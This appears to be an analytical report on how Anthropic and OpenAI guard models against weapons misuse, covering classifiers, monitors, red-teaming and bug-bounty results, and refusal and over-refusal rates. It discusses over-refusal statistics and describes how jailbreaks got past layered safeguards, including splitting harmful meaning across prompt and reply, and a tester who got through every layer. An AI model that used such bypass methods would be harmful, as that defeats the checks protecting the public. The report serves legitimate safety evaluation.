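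Finally, Anthropic tried many combinations of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within preset limits on false alarms, such as at most 0.5 percentage points of extra refusals on multi-turn WildChat conversations. So the company first decides how many harmless users it is willing to block, and the miss rate depends on that limit.

### The red-teaming results and their price

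The paper tests two different systems, and it is easy to credit one with the other's results.

The first was a prototype covering all CBRN weapons. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it, of whom about 183 were active, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The attackers had to get answers to ten forbidden questions. A language model graded each answer against a list of details that a helpful-only model typically gives, and the answer counted if it scored at least half as well as the helpful-only model's. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the attackers spent 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval: about 3,200 to 7,400).

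None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions at half detail, though nine had more than six. At full detail, no report had more than five, and the most successful attacker reached six by combining several reports. Partial success matters less for weapons than for most misuse, because a weapons project involves many steps. If an attacker gets a detailed answer 60% of the time and needs ten in a row, the chance of success is about 0.6%. That calculation assumes the answers are independent. A universal jailbreak is dangerous because if it works for one step, it probably works for the next.

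The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, too much for a commercial product. The thousands of hours of testing without a universal jailbreak therefore don't show that a system that refused less would be equally robust.

The researchers later replayed a tenth of the attackers' prompts against different combinations of safeguards:

| Protection | Share of attack prompts that succeeded |
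|---|---|
| None (helpful-only model) | about 16% |
| Refusal training | about 14% |
| Refusal training and input classifier | 2% |
| Refusal training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

Even the unprotected model gave a useful answer to only 16% of the prompts, probably because attackers had altered their questions so much to get past the safeguards. Refusal training stopped roughly one in eight of the attacks that worked on that model, and the two classifiers then stopped about 96% of the rest.

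Refusals did poorly on these prompts, but skilled people wrote the prompts specifically to get past Claude's safeguards. The results are weak evidence about plain requests for a nerve agent, which refusal training may well stop by itself. Measuring how much Claude's refusals add to safety would require another test, with both classifiers around a helpful-only model, to see how much more gets through without refusals.

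The second system was one Anthropic could plausibly deploy. It guarded the latest Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using smaller classifiers, a longer list of harmless topics and rules covering only chemical weapons. The researchers tested it with jailbreak techniques absent from the classifiers' training data, keeping only attempts that worked on a helpful-only model. With refusal training alone, 86% of these attempts succeeded. Adding the classifiers reduced this to 4.4%, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. Refusal training alone therefore stopped 14% of the attempts, close to the one in eight from the first test, although the two sets of prompts came from different sources.

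The classifiers increased refusals on a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. The increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. The classifiers also increased the compute needed to run Claude by 23.7%. Refusals also increase when the classifiers cover more subjects. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the broader CBRN rules, the false-positive rate on Claude.ai traffic was about 1.74%.

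A public challenge followed, this time with eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, four did so on all eight, and each needed at least an estimated 33 hours. Anthropic later counted one universal jailbreak from the exercise. The classifiers could be beaten, but it took about a working week of skilled effort, whereas jailbreaks for models protected only by refusals were freely available online.

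### What the exchange classifier changed

Attackers learned to spread harmful meaning across the prompt and the reply, so that neither looked dangerous on its own to a classifier. Cunningham and colleagues made an exchange classifier, which checks both together, by running their existing input classifier on the reply as well as the prompt. This worked well, so they didn't need to train a new kind of model.

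It took 50% more compute to run because a larger model now had to read every reply. Most of the later engineering aimed to reduce this, first with the two-stage arrangement and then by using a probe as the first stage.

| System | Computing cost (original = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities per million attack queries | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
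| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Final version with probe | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

According to Anthropic, the final system adds roughly 1% to the computing needed for Claude Opus 4 traffic, compared with 23.7% for the first generation. This affects safety indirectly, since a classifier that adds almost a quarter is hard to justify on every model and product.

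Anthropic advertises an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older two-classifier design for comparison, it refused only 0.073% of production traffic. From that baseline, the drop is about a third, and the final system refuses slightly more than the two intermediate ones. Much of the advertised improvement therefore happened before Anthropic added the exchange classifier, perhaps through better training data or different thresholds.

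It is also uncertain whether the final system is more robust than the intermediate ones. Attackers found one serious vulnerability in it in about 198,000 attempts. A second would have doubled the rate to around 10 per million, worse than either intermediate system. The evidence is stronger that replacing separate classifiers with the exchange classifier improved robustness. Attackers found 13 vulnerabilities in the old system, including four attacks that got the model to answer every question and took 27 hours of work on average. They found one such attack against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours.

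The paid attackers found no jailbreak that made the two-stage system answer every question, but experts working outside the bounty program did, with substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty tests a system only against the people who take part, and a well-resourced attacker may be better than any of them.

Successful attacks often also make a model's answers less accurate. When Cunningham and colleagues tried two attacks on Claude Opus 4, its accuracy on graduate-level science questions fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. This helps the defender, since a novice can't tell which parts of the advice are wrong. But the drop differed between the attacks, and a better attack might cause a smaller one, which is a reason not to rely on this effect.

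### The case for releasing Claude Opus 4

By May 2025 Anthropic could no longer rule out that its newest model, Claude Opus 4, would significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain or use CBRN weapons. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for dangerous capabilities, such a model must meet the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Deployment Standard, which requires protection against "persistent attempts to misuse" it. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) explains why the company thought it had met the standard.

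Anthropic interpreted the standard as requiring it to identify the most likely routes to harm and put "significant obstacles" in them. It considered the most important route to be a universal jailbreak that anyone can find online, used by someone who needs dozens of answers over weeks or months. Anthropic rejected a numerical target, arguing that nobody can yet measure the risk of AI-assisted weapons, and acknowledged that a reader could interpret the policy more strictly.

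The policy lists seven criteria:

| Criterion | What Anthropic had to show | Evidence it published |
|---|---|---|
| Threat modeling | It has mapped the ways an attacker could cause catastrophe | A summary, with the details kept internal |
| Defense in depth | Later layers catch what earlier ones miss | Refusal training, input and output classifiers, and several ways of discovering jailbreaks |
| Red-teaming | Realistic attackers are highly unlikely to get dangerous help consistently | Attacks on earlier classifiers, automated tests of new ones, and a bug bounty |
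| Rapid remediation | It can find and fix a breach promptly | An experiment in retraining the classifiers |
| Monitoring | It has specified what evidence would show acceptable risk, and how it will review it | A list of things to watch, with a review at least once a year |
| Trusted users | Customers with fewer safeguards are under equivalent controls | A description of manual vetting and monitoring |
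| Third-party environments | Models on partners' platforms meet the same criteria | None, for confidentiality |

Outsiders can't check the third-party criterion at all, and they can check threat modeling only in outline. Not being able to check the threat modeling fully weakens the other evidence too, because every test depends on Anthropic having identified the right threats.

The red-teaming evidence comes partly from older systems. Anthropic notes that the classifiers it deployed were smaller than the ones people had attacked for thousands of hours, and that it had tuned them to block fewer harmless requests. Either change could make them weaker, so Anthropic ran automated comparisons. The release candidate blocked 98.3% of a set of earlier successful attacks, compared with 93.1% for the older system. It also blocked 99.7% of about 10,000 jailbroken versions of 25 harmful biology questions.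 These results are reassuring about known attacks, but they can't show how the new classifiers would hold up against someone who spent 50 hours looking for a weakness specific to them.

The much lower block rates on two public biology tests, 64.6% and 72.3%, may not indicate worse performance. Both tests leave out the most hazardous questions, so a well-targeted classifier should let some of their content through.

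To test rapid remediation, Anthropic split about 16,000 red-teaming prompts by date, had a language model produce variations on the earlier attacks, and trained a classifier on them. The success rate of attacks in the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took another hour or two, though deploying it could take days. The false positive rate on one set of graduate-level biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Each quick fix therefore blocks more of biologists' harmless questions, unless Anthropic also adds harmless examples to compensate.

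Anthropic gives less evidence for the remaining criteria. It lists what it will monitor, from leaked customer credentials to black markets in jailbreaks, but sets almost no numerical thresholds for action. The closest it comes is a forecast that an effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would exist on one day in every five to ten, or less often. For trusted users, it describes checks on the organization, its information security and its compliance with policy, and concludes that misuse by this route is unlikely.

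That forecast means Anthropic expected a public method of breaking its main defense to exist perhaps 10% to 20% of the time, and still thought the risk acceptable. Its reasoning assumes that a weapons project takes weeks, so an attacker who loses access after a day can't get continuing help. Anthropic admits it isn't sure of this, because someone might extract a good plan in one sitting and carry it out alone. It says its protection is weaker against such threats and against kinds of weapons projects it did not focus on.

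A small trial gives some support to the idea that a jailbroken model is less useful to an attacker than one without safeguards. Anthropic asked 24 people with scientific backgrounds but no biology experience to plan how to acquire a virus. Eight had only the internet, eight had a helpful-only model, and eight had a safeguarded model with a tool that ran a known jailbreak. The helpful-only group did significantly better than the other two, and the jailbreak group did no better than the internet group. With only eight people per group, though, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit from the jailbreak. Anthropic also warns against assuming that other jailbreaks would be as unhelpful.

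### How little the case depends on refusals

The ASL-3 case lists refusal training as one item under defense in depth, carried over from the less demanding ASL-2 standard. The policy suggests that a developer might use refusal techniques to show high overall recall (the share of harmful requests it catches), but Anthropic gives no such figure for Claude's refusals. The block rates are for the classifiers, and the remediation experiment retrains them.

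Anthropic gives a good reason for this, writing that many effective, widely known universal jailbreaks can get around the refusals of most current models. Its threat model concerns people who will use such jailbreaks, so it treats the model's own refusals as close to useless against them. Refusals stopped one in eight of the replayed attacks, which supports that judgment.

Refusals carry little weight in the argument, so a Claude model that refused less could pass the same assessment with nearly the same evidence, and readers of the report couldn't tell that the model layer had weakened. Anthropic was describing a layer it already considered inadequate for the job, not using the classifiers to excuse weakening it.

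Protection is weaker when the classifiers aren't running. Anthropic notes that an outage of the output classifiers that led the model to answer harmful queries would be somewhat like a universal jailbreak in circulation, but worse. It expects such events to be rare. During one, protection would depend on the input classifier, if it was still working, and on the model's own refusals, whose strength is unpublished. For customers with an exemption, the classifier is off by design and vetting takes its place.

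### Claude as one safeguard among several

Claude's published constitution, which describes how Anthropic wants the model to behave, gives a general reason for refusing less: Claude is not the only safeguard against misuse. A model that acted as if it were the only safeguard would have to treat any slightly suspicious request as if the worst possible person had sent it.

A simple calculation shows what the argument depends on. Suppose a share p of the people who send a certain request mean harm. Answering gives each honest user a benefit B, and each malicious user who gets the answer causes harm H. Let c be the chance that the other safeguards fail to stop a malicious user whom the model has helped. Answering does more good than harm if:

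(1 − p) × B > p × c × H

In an invented example, one person in 1,000 is malicious, B = 1 and H = 5,000. If the model is the only safeguard, c is 1 and the expected harm of 5 outweighs the benefit of 0.999, so the model should refuse. If other safeguards stop 95% of misuse, c is 0.05 and the expected harm falls to 0.25, so the model should answer the same request from the same people.

The classifiers' advantages support this division of labor. Anthropic can write down which parts of chemistry are forbidden and which aren't, and can measure the effect on real traffic. Classifiers are also quick to update. Sharma and colleagues found that Anthropic could build a new one in under an hour, whereas training a model to resist successful attacks didn't reliably carry over to new settings, for example from text to code. Classifiers also spare honest users from suspicion. A nurse who asks about lethal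 doses gets a straight answer from the model, while a separate system checks for the few exchanges that resemble weapons work.

But c varies, and the argument works only where c is well below 1. Before the much broader classifiers of 2026, no safeguard comparable to the Constitutional Classifiers covered requests for help with a romance scam. Anthropic also commits to checking whether it can still provide real-time classifiers on each of its products, which suggests that it couldn't take coverage across products for granted.

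Anthropic also has safeguards against misuse unrelated to weapons. It describes classifiers that steer Claude's replies and systems that summarize many interactions to find accounts whose misuse is visible only in aggregate. When tests showed that Claude's ability to operate a computer could help spammers, Anthropic built new detection methods before launch and an option to switch the feature off for suspicious accounts. So c is probably below 1 for some kinds of fraud and hacking too, though it is unclear how far below because Anthropic gives no miss rates for these systems. Many of them also act on the account after the model has answered, which limits a spammer who needs thousands of messages but doesn't stop someone from getting a single threatening letter.

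Having two layers can also make it easier to justify weakening each one. Sharma and colleagues describe their classifiers as one layer among several, including the model itself, and accept that no single classifier will be perfectly robust. If Anthropic lets the model answer more because the classifier is there, and sets the classifier to block less because the model is there, both decisions can look reasonable while a larger share of misuse gets past both layers.

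Anthropic's changes only partly match the argument. The training that reduced Claude 3.7 Sonnet's refusals covered many topics, while the strongest new safeguards covered only weapons. For weapons, Anthropic can point to a second layer of protection with measured performance. For fraud, harassment or stalking, the case for fewer refusals rests mostly on the model getting better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores are some evidence of this improvement, but they combine every kind of toxic prompt into a single number.

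## OpenAI in 2025: from refusing to safe completion, with monitors for biology

In 2025, OpenAI narrowed the grounds on which its models should refuse, then built a new monitor for biological threats, and later replaced its refusal training with a method that rewards the most helpful answer the policy allows. OpenAI said the new training made its models both safer and more helpful. If so, the models got better at telling harmful from harmless, rather than just refusing less often.

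### The Model Spec of February 2025

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. The company published the first version in May 2024 and a major revision in February 2025. OpenAI's announcement, *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), gives intellectual freedom as a main reason for the changes. AI tools increasingly shape public discussion, so OpenAI wanted people to be able to explore and debate without arbitrary restrictions. It wrote that no idea is inherently off limits, provided the model isn't causing significant harm.

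The Spec (OpenAI, 2025) lists refusing to engage with controversial topics as one way a model might steer its users, alongside psychological manipulation and hiding relevant facts. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update* quotes a blunter line, that refusing to discuss a topic is "itself a form of agenda". According to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the rule that no topic is off limits is a guideline, the level of instruction that users and developers can most easily override. The "Stay in bounds" rules, which OpenAI intends as a complete list of reasons to refuse, also override it. A request that breaks none of those rules should get an answer, even if the topic is uncomfortable.

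The revision kept the ban on dangerous technical information, which OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* had included in 2024 as a rule against "information hazards." The first version had also included an instruction for models to respect social norms, but this no longer appears among the main goals.

The revised Spec relies heavily on stated intent for requests that might help someone break the law. The model should refuse a user who reveals an illegal purpose, even if it would give someone else the same information, because helping would be an implicit endorsement. If the purpose is unclear and no other rule forbids an answer, the model should usually assume good intentions and comply, and it should never question users about their purpose to decide whether to refuse. For example, it should calculate the volume of a spherical bomb for someone who gives no purpose, but not for someone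 who wants to know how much explosive to buy. Refusing does little to prevent harm in this case, because the formula is taught in school.

OpenAI also told models to translate, summarize or reformat sensitive material that the user supplies. It reasoned that this adds little risk because the user already has the material and many other tools can do the same. The model still shouldn't fill in missing parts or fix errors in instructions for causing harm.

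The Spec does not cover all misuse. OpenAI wrote that spamming and scamming are hard to prevent through the model's behavior and that it handles them mainly at the system level. This reasoning resembles the argument in Claude's constitution that the model is not the only safeguard, and has the same weakness, because OpenAI gave no figures for how much of this misuse its other safeguards stop.

OpenAI reported that its models followed the Spec significantly better than its best system of May 2024. It credited most of the gain to better training but acknowledged that policy changes might explain some of it.

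### How safe completion works

Users can easily get around a rule based on intent by not mentioning their intent. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) gives an example from OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model trained to refuse. The model fully answered a request, worded like an engineering exercise, for the electrical specifications needed to set off a fireworks composition from a distance. It refused when asked for the same information more bluntly.

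Safe completion, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025, judges the model's answer rather than the user's request. GPT-5 declined to give specifications even for the engineering version of the prompt. It pointed to safety standards and manufacturers' data, and offered a circuit template without numbers. In this case, GPT-5 gave less information than the model trained to refuse.

To create training examples, OpenAI gives a model the written policy for a type of request and has it reason about the policy before replying. A second model removes unsafe examples. OpenAI then trains the new model on the remaining reasoning and replies, but leaves the policy out of the prompt so that the model learns to apply it from memory. OpenAI used the same procedure for o3, but with only two choices, comply or refuse. The new examples include three: a direct answer to a harmless request, a general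 answer without operational detail, and a refusal that explains itself and suggests alternatives.

Reinforcement learning then refines this behavior with a simple reward:

reward = h × s

Here h is the helpfulness of the reply and s is its safety, both from 0 to 1. A serious policy violation gets s = 0, and a minor one gets something in between. A reply counts as helpful if it does what the user asked or if it serves the user's wider goals, for example through a well-explained refusal with useful alternatives. These invented scores show what the formula encourages:

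| Reply to a dual-use request | Helpfulness h | Safety s | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Refusal with useful alternatives | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| General explanation | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.70 |
| General explanation with slightly too much detail | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |

A bare refusal receives almost no reward, so the model learns to offer something better. The answer in the last row receives the most, even though it breaks the policy slightly. Multiplying the scores keeps seriously unsafe answers from being rewarded, but a small violation can still increase the reward if it makes the answer much more useful. How often this happens in training depends on how sharply the grader lowers s for minor violations.

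OpenAI also changed the policy that determines the safety score, s. Its old rules on illegal activity told the model to refuse anything that sought, or too closely resembled, instructions for wrongdoing. The new test is "meaningful facilitation", meaning whether the answer would materially lower the barrier to harm. The model can now answer a question about how car thieves operate with a broad overview of well-known methods, which it might have refused to give before. It should still refuse a user who announces a wish to do harm, even if the information would otherwise be allowed.

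OpenAI deliberately made its policy more permissive. It introduced the new training method at the same time, so a drop in refusals could come from either change.

### Safety, helpfulness and severity

Yuan and colleagues compared two pairs of models. In the controlled pair, only the safety training differed. The other pair, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking (the reasoning version of GPT-5), also differed in many other ways. The researchers drew about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, collected four replies to each prompt from every model, and had another model grade the replies.

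In the controlled pair, safe completion improved safety on dual-use prompts and left it about the same on harmless and malicious ones, except for a small decline on malicious requests for help with illegal activity. Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures there are probably less serious. A reward that sometimes fails to penalize slightly too much detail would produce this pattern, but they don't test that explanation. GPT-5 Thinking scored 9 percentage points higher than o3 for safety on dual-use prompts and 10 points higher on malicious ones.

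The largest gain in helpfulness in the controlled pair, more than one point on a four-point scale, was on malicious prompts. The researchers scored helpfulness only for replies they had already graded safe, so the gain does not come from unsafe replies. A bare refusal gets 1 and a reply that only educates the user about safety gets 2, so a model can gain a full point by refusing more constructively. *ALTSTEER* (2026) pursues that improvement separately, making refusals more useful without changing which requests the model refuses.

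People also compared the models on 2,000 prompts about illegal activity. They didn't see OpenAI's policy. If they had, a more permissive policy could have made the new models look safer.

| | Refusal training | Safe completion |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair: replies people rated safe | 87% | 90% |
| Controlled pair: chosen as more helpful | 30% | 53% |
| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking: replies people rated safe | 85% | 90% |
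| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking: chosen as more helpful | 32% | 56% |
| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking: unsafe biology replies with moderate or high potential harm | 42.7% | 14.7% |

The last row comes from a separate, automatically graded test of 620 prompts related to biological risk. It covers only replies that the grader judged unsafe, and among these, GPT-5's were much milder. GPT-5 also produced fewer unsafe replies, so the share of all replies that were seriously harmful fell by at least 65%.

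The two models in the controlled pair were about equally safe on the same biology prompts, and safe completion raised helpfulness by roughly half a point. Much of GPT-5's lower failure rate in biology therefore probably came from changes other than safe completion, such as a more capable model or more training on biological threats. The milder failures are easier to attribute to safe completion, because they also appeared in the controlled pair.

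### The two-tier biology monitor

OpenAI had a monitor before it introduced safe completion. CADE Project's *OpenAI deploys new safeguards for AI models to curb biothreat risks* describes one that checked prompts to o3 and o4-mini for dangerous biology and chemistry. OpenAI introduced a more elaborate version in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, which can browse websites and run code for users.

ChatGPT agent was the first model that OpenAI treated as "High" capability in biology and chemistry under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. A model reaches this level if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this but was taking precautions. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats,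 called the classification a significant step.

OpenAI divides risky biology into three main categories. Biological weaponization covers help with little or no legitimate use, such as evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. High-risk dual-use biology covers help that would meaningfully assist someone designing, growing or deploying a self-replicating agent, even if the goal is to develop a vaccine. Low-risk dual-use biology covers general explanations that wouldn't enable someone to do the laboratory work. OpenAI trained the model to refuse weaponization requests and never to give detailed, actionable help on dual-use topics.

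The monitor has two stages. A fast topical classifier decides whether content is about biology. If it is, a reasoning model decides which category the reply belongs to and whether the user may see it. The system checks user messages, calls to outside tools and final answers.

| | Recall | Precision | Test material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topical classifier | 96.0% | 73.7% | Examples representing ordinary traffic |
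| Reasoning monitor | 83.8% | 64.7% | Earlier jailbreaks that had fooled the monitor, and borderline dual-use cases |

False alarms from the topical classifier matter little, as in Anthropic's two-stage system, but a false alarm from the reasoning monitor can block a legitimate biologist. About 35% of the monitor's alarms in this test were false, so its precision (the share of alarms that are correct) was about 65%. OpenAI accepted this error rate to catch more dangerous content.

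The stages work in sequence, so dangerous content gets through if either one misses it. If the published rates applied to the same material, the two stages together would miss 16% to 20% of it. That estimate is pessimistic for ordinary dangerous requests, because OpenAI chose hard cases to test the reasoning monitor and the system checks each exchange at several points. It is a fairer guide to what a skilled attacker might achieve.

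OpenAI kept the same monitor for GPT-5 Thinking and its smaller version. OpenAI repeated the July figures in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) and explained that it hadn't retested the monitor because the underlying models were the same. But the monitor's inputs had changed. A model trained to give general answers probably produces more text near the line between low-risk and high-risk biology, where the monitor has the most difficulty.

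### Attacks on the safeguards

The groups that tried to break the protections included FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization; the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body; and participants on Gray Swan, a platform for attacking AI systems.

| Testers | System | Effort | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 specialists with biosafety-related PhDs | ChatGPT agent | 179 submissions | 16 exceeded OpenAI's risk threshold |
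| FAR.AI | ChatGPT agent | 40 hours | Three partial bypasses |
| UK AISI | o3 and early safeguards | Four rounds | Seven universal jailbreaks, which also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent |
| 19 specialists with biology PhDs | GPT-5 Thinking | About 380 hours | 46 reports, three with practically useful information |
| FAR.AI | GPT-5 Thinking | 80 hours | One possible full bypass, with much worse answers |
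| Gray Swan | GPT-5 Thinking | 28,367 attempts | 277 successful jailbreak reports (0.98%) |
| UK AISI | GPT-5 Thinking | Not given | Several jailbreaks of the model, one of which passed every layer |

OpenAI either patched the problems in ChatGPT agent before release or decided on review that the content was allowed. It was still patching UK AISI's full bypass of GPT-5 when it published the system card.

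The Gray Swan results come closest to measuring how the layers fail together. OpenAI reviewed 60 of the successful jailbreaks, found that its monitor would have blocked 58, and judged the other two harmless. By that judgment, the monitor caught every real failure in the sample. It would also have blocked the three useful reports from the biology specialists. Unlike the overall recall figure, these tests measure the monitor on requests that the model had already failed to stop. But the 60 cases are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because OpenAI took ten from each of six groups of similar jailbreaks.

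UK AISI was a stronger attacker because OpenAI gave it versions of the models without refusals, access to the monitors' reasoning, and the ability to switch off selected safeguards. Its success shows that the layers can fail together when someone designs an attack against all of them, though ordinary attackers, who have none of this access, may not get through as easily. FAR.AI warned that ChatGPT agent relied so heavily on monitoring that the monitor could become a single point of failure.

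### Account enforcement

OpenAI expects a biological weapons project to require weeks or months of repeated questions, which gives the company time to find the person asking. Automated systems and human reviewers scan conversations for signs of such a project. OpenAI bans offenders, tries to stop them from returning under other accounts, and may notify the police in extreme cases.

While developing ChatGPT agent, OpenAI tested its enforcement system by running two days of red-team traffic through it. The system queued every active tester for review, and staff banned them all. The testers were attacking the product intensively, so they were much easier to notice than someone who spreads a few careful questions over several months.

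Enforcement is more complicated for GPT-5's API because OpenAI may not know which of a customer's users sent a request. OpenAI introduced an identifier that lets customers distinguish their users, so that it can block one person without cutting off the customer's whole service. It can also hold back each reply to a flagged user until the monitor has checked it.

None of these protections would help if someone stole the model's weights and ran a copy elsewhere. OpenAI describes security controls against theft, but *ChatGPT Agent*, an outside assessment of the launch, argues that a claim that OpenAI has met its own security standard is "basically unfalsifiable from the outside".

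### Whether OpenAI loosened the model

OpenAI published scores for the models without the monitor, on two sets of difficult biology prompts. Expressed as miss rates, they are:

| | o3 | ChatGPT agent | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts from biology red-teamers | 17.1% | 12.1% | 7.9% |
| Risky prompts resembling ordinary traffic | 10.1% | 3.1% | 4.3% |

GPT-5 Thinking let through less than half as many harmful requests as o3 on both sets and gave more helpful answers. This left the monitor less to catch, whereas a developer using a classifier to excuse a weaker model would leave the classifier more to catch. On this evidence, OpenAI did not weaken the model layer in biology.

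ChatGPT agent is a useful second comparison because it came out three weeks before GPT-5 and OpenAI described no safe-completion training for it. It already showed much of GPT-5's improvement over o3. GPT-5 did better on the red-team prompts, but those came from a campaign against ChatGPT agent, so they probably targeted its weaknesses. On the prompts resembling ordinary traffic, GPT-5's miss rate was slightly higher, though OpenAI doesn't give the number of prompts, so the difference may be noise. These scores are good evidence that biology training improved during 2025, but weak evidence that safe completion caused the improvement.

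### Where partial answers depend on the monitor

Partial answers change the kind of mistake a model can make. Suppose a student asks why some viruses are hard to grow in a laboratory. Refusing reveals nothing but leaves the student without an answer. If the model answers in general terms instead, it has to judge how much detail to give, and it may include a detail that puts the reply in the high-risk category. The monitor then has to detect that detail in an otherwise acceptable explanation.

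Someone could also ask follow-up questions and combine many individually acceptable answers into something dangerous. OpenAI considered this risk low, citing a trial in which people without biology training took tests about making anthrax and the toxin abrin. With ChatGPT agent, they averaged 50.5% on abrin, compared with 44.7% without it, and 36.9% on anthrax, compared with 37.8%. OpenAI designed the trial to detect only a large effect, and each test lasted an hour, so it is weak evidence about someone who collects partial answers for weeks. Against that threat, account enforcement matters more than a monitor that classifies one reply at a time.

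Outside biology, the two-tier monitor offers no protection. The broader policy on illegal activity also allows general answers about theft and other crimes, and OpenAI did not rate GPT-5 as High capability in cybersecurity. The human ratings suggest that these answers were somewhat safer than before. The faster GPT-5 model, which handles most ChatGPT questions, was significantly safer than GPT-4o on requests about illegal activity, an improvement OpenAI credited to safe completion. But it was significantly worse on threatening hate speech and sexually exploitative content. OpenAI judged the sexual content failures low in severity and promised improvements in both areas.

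## OpenAI in 2026: the model layer slips in GPT-5.6 and is rebuilt in GPT-6 Astra

During 2025, OpenAI's models got better at handling dangerous biology requests without help from a monitor. That trend reversed for a few months in 2026. GPT-5.6, released in July, let through slightly more of these requests than GPT-5.5 when OpenAI tested both with external safeguards off. It also refused far fewer harmless requests, and OpenAI added new classifiers around it. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, had much stronger refusals of its own. OpenAI published scores for both new models without external safeguards, so outsiders can see how the models' own protection changed.

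GPT-5.6 is a family of three models: Sol, the flagship; Terra, which costs less; and Luna, the fastest and cheapest. OpenAI treats all three as "High" capability in biology and chemistry, as it did GPT-5. It also treats them as "High" in cybersecurity, which it did not do for GPT-5.

### Biology scores for the model alone

The scores below come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). OpenAI took the test prompts from real use, red-teaming and synthetic data kept out of training. The benign requests are low-risk questions about advanced biology.

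| | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe requests handled safely | 90.0% | 96.1% | 95.8% | 94.3% |
| Dual-use requests handled safely | 92.1% | 95.5% | 92.6% | 91.1% |
| Benign requests not over-refused | 84.8% | 69.6% | 91.7% | 98.9% |

Between GPT-5.5 and Sol, the miss rate rose from 4.2% to 5.7% on severe requests and from 7.4% to 8.9% on dual-use requests. Needless refusals fell from 8.3% of benign requests to 1.1%. OpenAI fairly describes the first change as a "slight safety regression" and the second as a meaningful reduction in over-refusal.

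In the earlier columns, GPT-5.4 missed far fewer severe requests than GPT-5.2 but refused twice as many benign ones, as if OpenAI had mostly lowered the threshold for refusing. GPT-5.5 then removed most of those needless refusals while its miss rate for severe requests barely rose, so it must have been better at telling severe requests from benign ones. Its miss rate for dual-use requests did rise, from 4.5% to 7.4%. About three quarters of the fall in over-refusal since GPT-5.4 came with GPT-5.5, before the new classifiers existed.

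Sol continued in the same direction and also did slightly worse on severe requests. It still did much better than GPT-5.2 on severe and benign requests, but slightly worse on dual-use ones. Most likely, OpenAI's models became much better at recognizing harmless biology over this period, and Sol also became slightly more likely to answer.

The slip might be partly noise, because OpenAI doesn't say how many prompts it used. In August it updated the versions of Sol and Luna in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the report on that update, says the new Sol handled 95.4% of severe requests and 94.5% of dual-use requests safely, and describes this as on par with July. If a rise of 3.4 percentage points on dual-use requests counts as no real change, a fall of 1.5 points may not mean much either. But every version of GPT-5.6 that OpenAI tested, including Terra and both releases of Luna, scored below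 GPT-5.5 on severe requests. These results aren't independent, since the models probably share much of their safety training, but they make chance alone a less likely explanation.

The August table also omits the row for benign requests, so readers can't tell whether Sol's better dual-use score came from judging requests more accurately or from refusing more of them. The July version stayed in use in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and in ChatGPT Work.

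OpenAI had added training data to correct both the cases where earlier models refused too little and those where they refused too much, but only one of the two improved. It never described the weaker biology scores as an acceptable tradeoff that classifiers would make up for. But it based its decision to release the models on all the safeguards together, so a drop of this size didn't have to delay the launch.

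### Other subjects, with and without a monitor

In cybersecurity the model layer got stronger, at least against requests that weren't elaborately disguised. Sol responded safely to 98.1% of prompts from real use, up from 92.8% for GPT-5.5, and to 99.8% of synthetic prompts, up from 97.5%. The results include no matching over-refusal score for cybersecurity, so some of the improvement may have come from refusing more security work in general.

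OpenAI also tests models, without external safeguards, on subjects that its biology and cybersecurity monitor doesn't cover. It builds these tests around cases that earlier models handled badly, so failure rates are far higher than in everyday use.

| Replies within policy on difficult prompts | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent illegal behavior | 97.1% | 94.0% | 93.4% |
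| Nonviolent illegal behavior | 100% | 98.7% | 98.7% |
| Extremism | 100% | 92.5% | 96.2% |
| Gore | 83.1% | 80.0% | 70.8% |

OpenAI says GPT-5.6 performs similarly to earlier models except on gore. That is accurate when compared with GPT-5.5, but the miss rate on violent illegal behavior has more than doubled since GPT-5.4, from 2.9% to 6.6%. Gore is the least worrying category because a gruesome description doesn't help anyone commit a crime. The drop in refusals on violent crime matters more because this monitor can't compensate for it.

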